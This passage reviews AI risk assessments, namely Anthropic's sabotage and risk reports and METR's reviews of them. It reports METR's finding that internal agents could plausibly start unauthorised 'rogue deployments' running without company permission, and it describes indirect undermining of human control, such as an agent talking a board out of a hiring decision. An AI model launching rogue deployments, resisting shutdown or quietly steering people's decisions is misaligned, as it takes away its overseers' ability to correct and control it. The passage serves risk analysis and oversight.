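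Anthropic's assessments of its models have become slightly less reassuring. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk that misaligned actions by its models would contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* judged the risk from misalignment low. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that a model had severe, pervasive misalignment that the company had failed to detect. If one did, Anthropic thought its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

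METR's reviewers agreed in October that the risk was probably low. But in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

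The company's report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. The review may well catch mistakes, but it gives an AI some influence over whether people agree there is a problem, which is the second step of shutdown.

Limited capabilities are a weak safeguard when AI is advancing this fast. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR had much more access to Anthropic's data this time, and it again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low for the models that existed in mid-July. But it also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and Anthropic has released newer models since.

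METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to URIBurner's summary, the main finding was that agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", running without the company's permission, but couldn't have made them robust against people actively trying to shut them down.

That finding assumes people do try. METR left out "indirect undermining of human control", its term for behaviour that makes a later takeover easier without directly seizing power. An agent that talked a board out of hiring two route planners would probably count.
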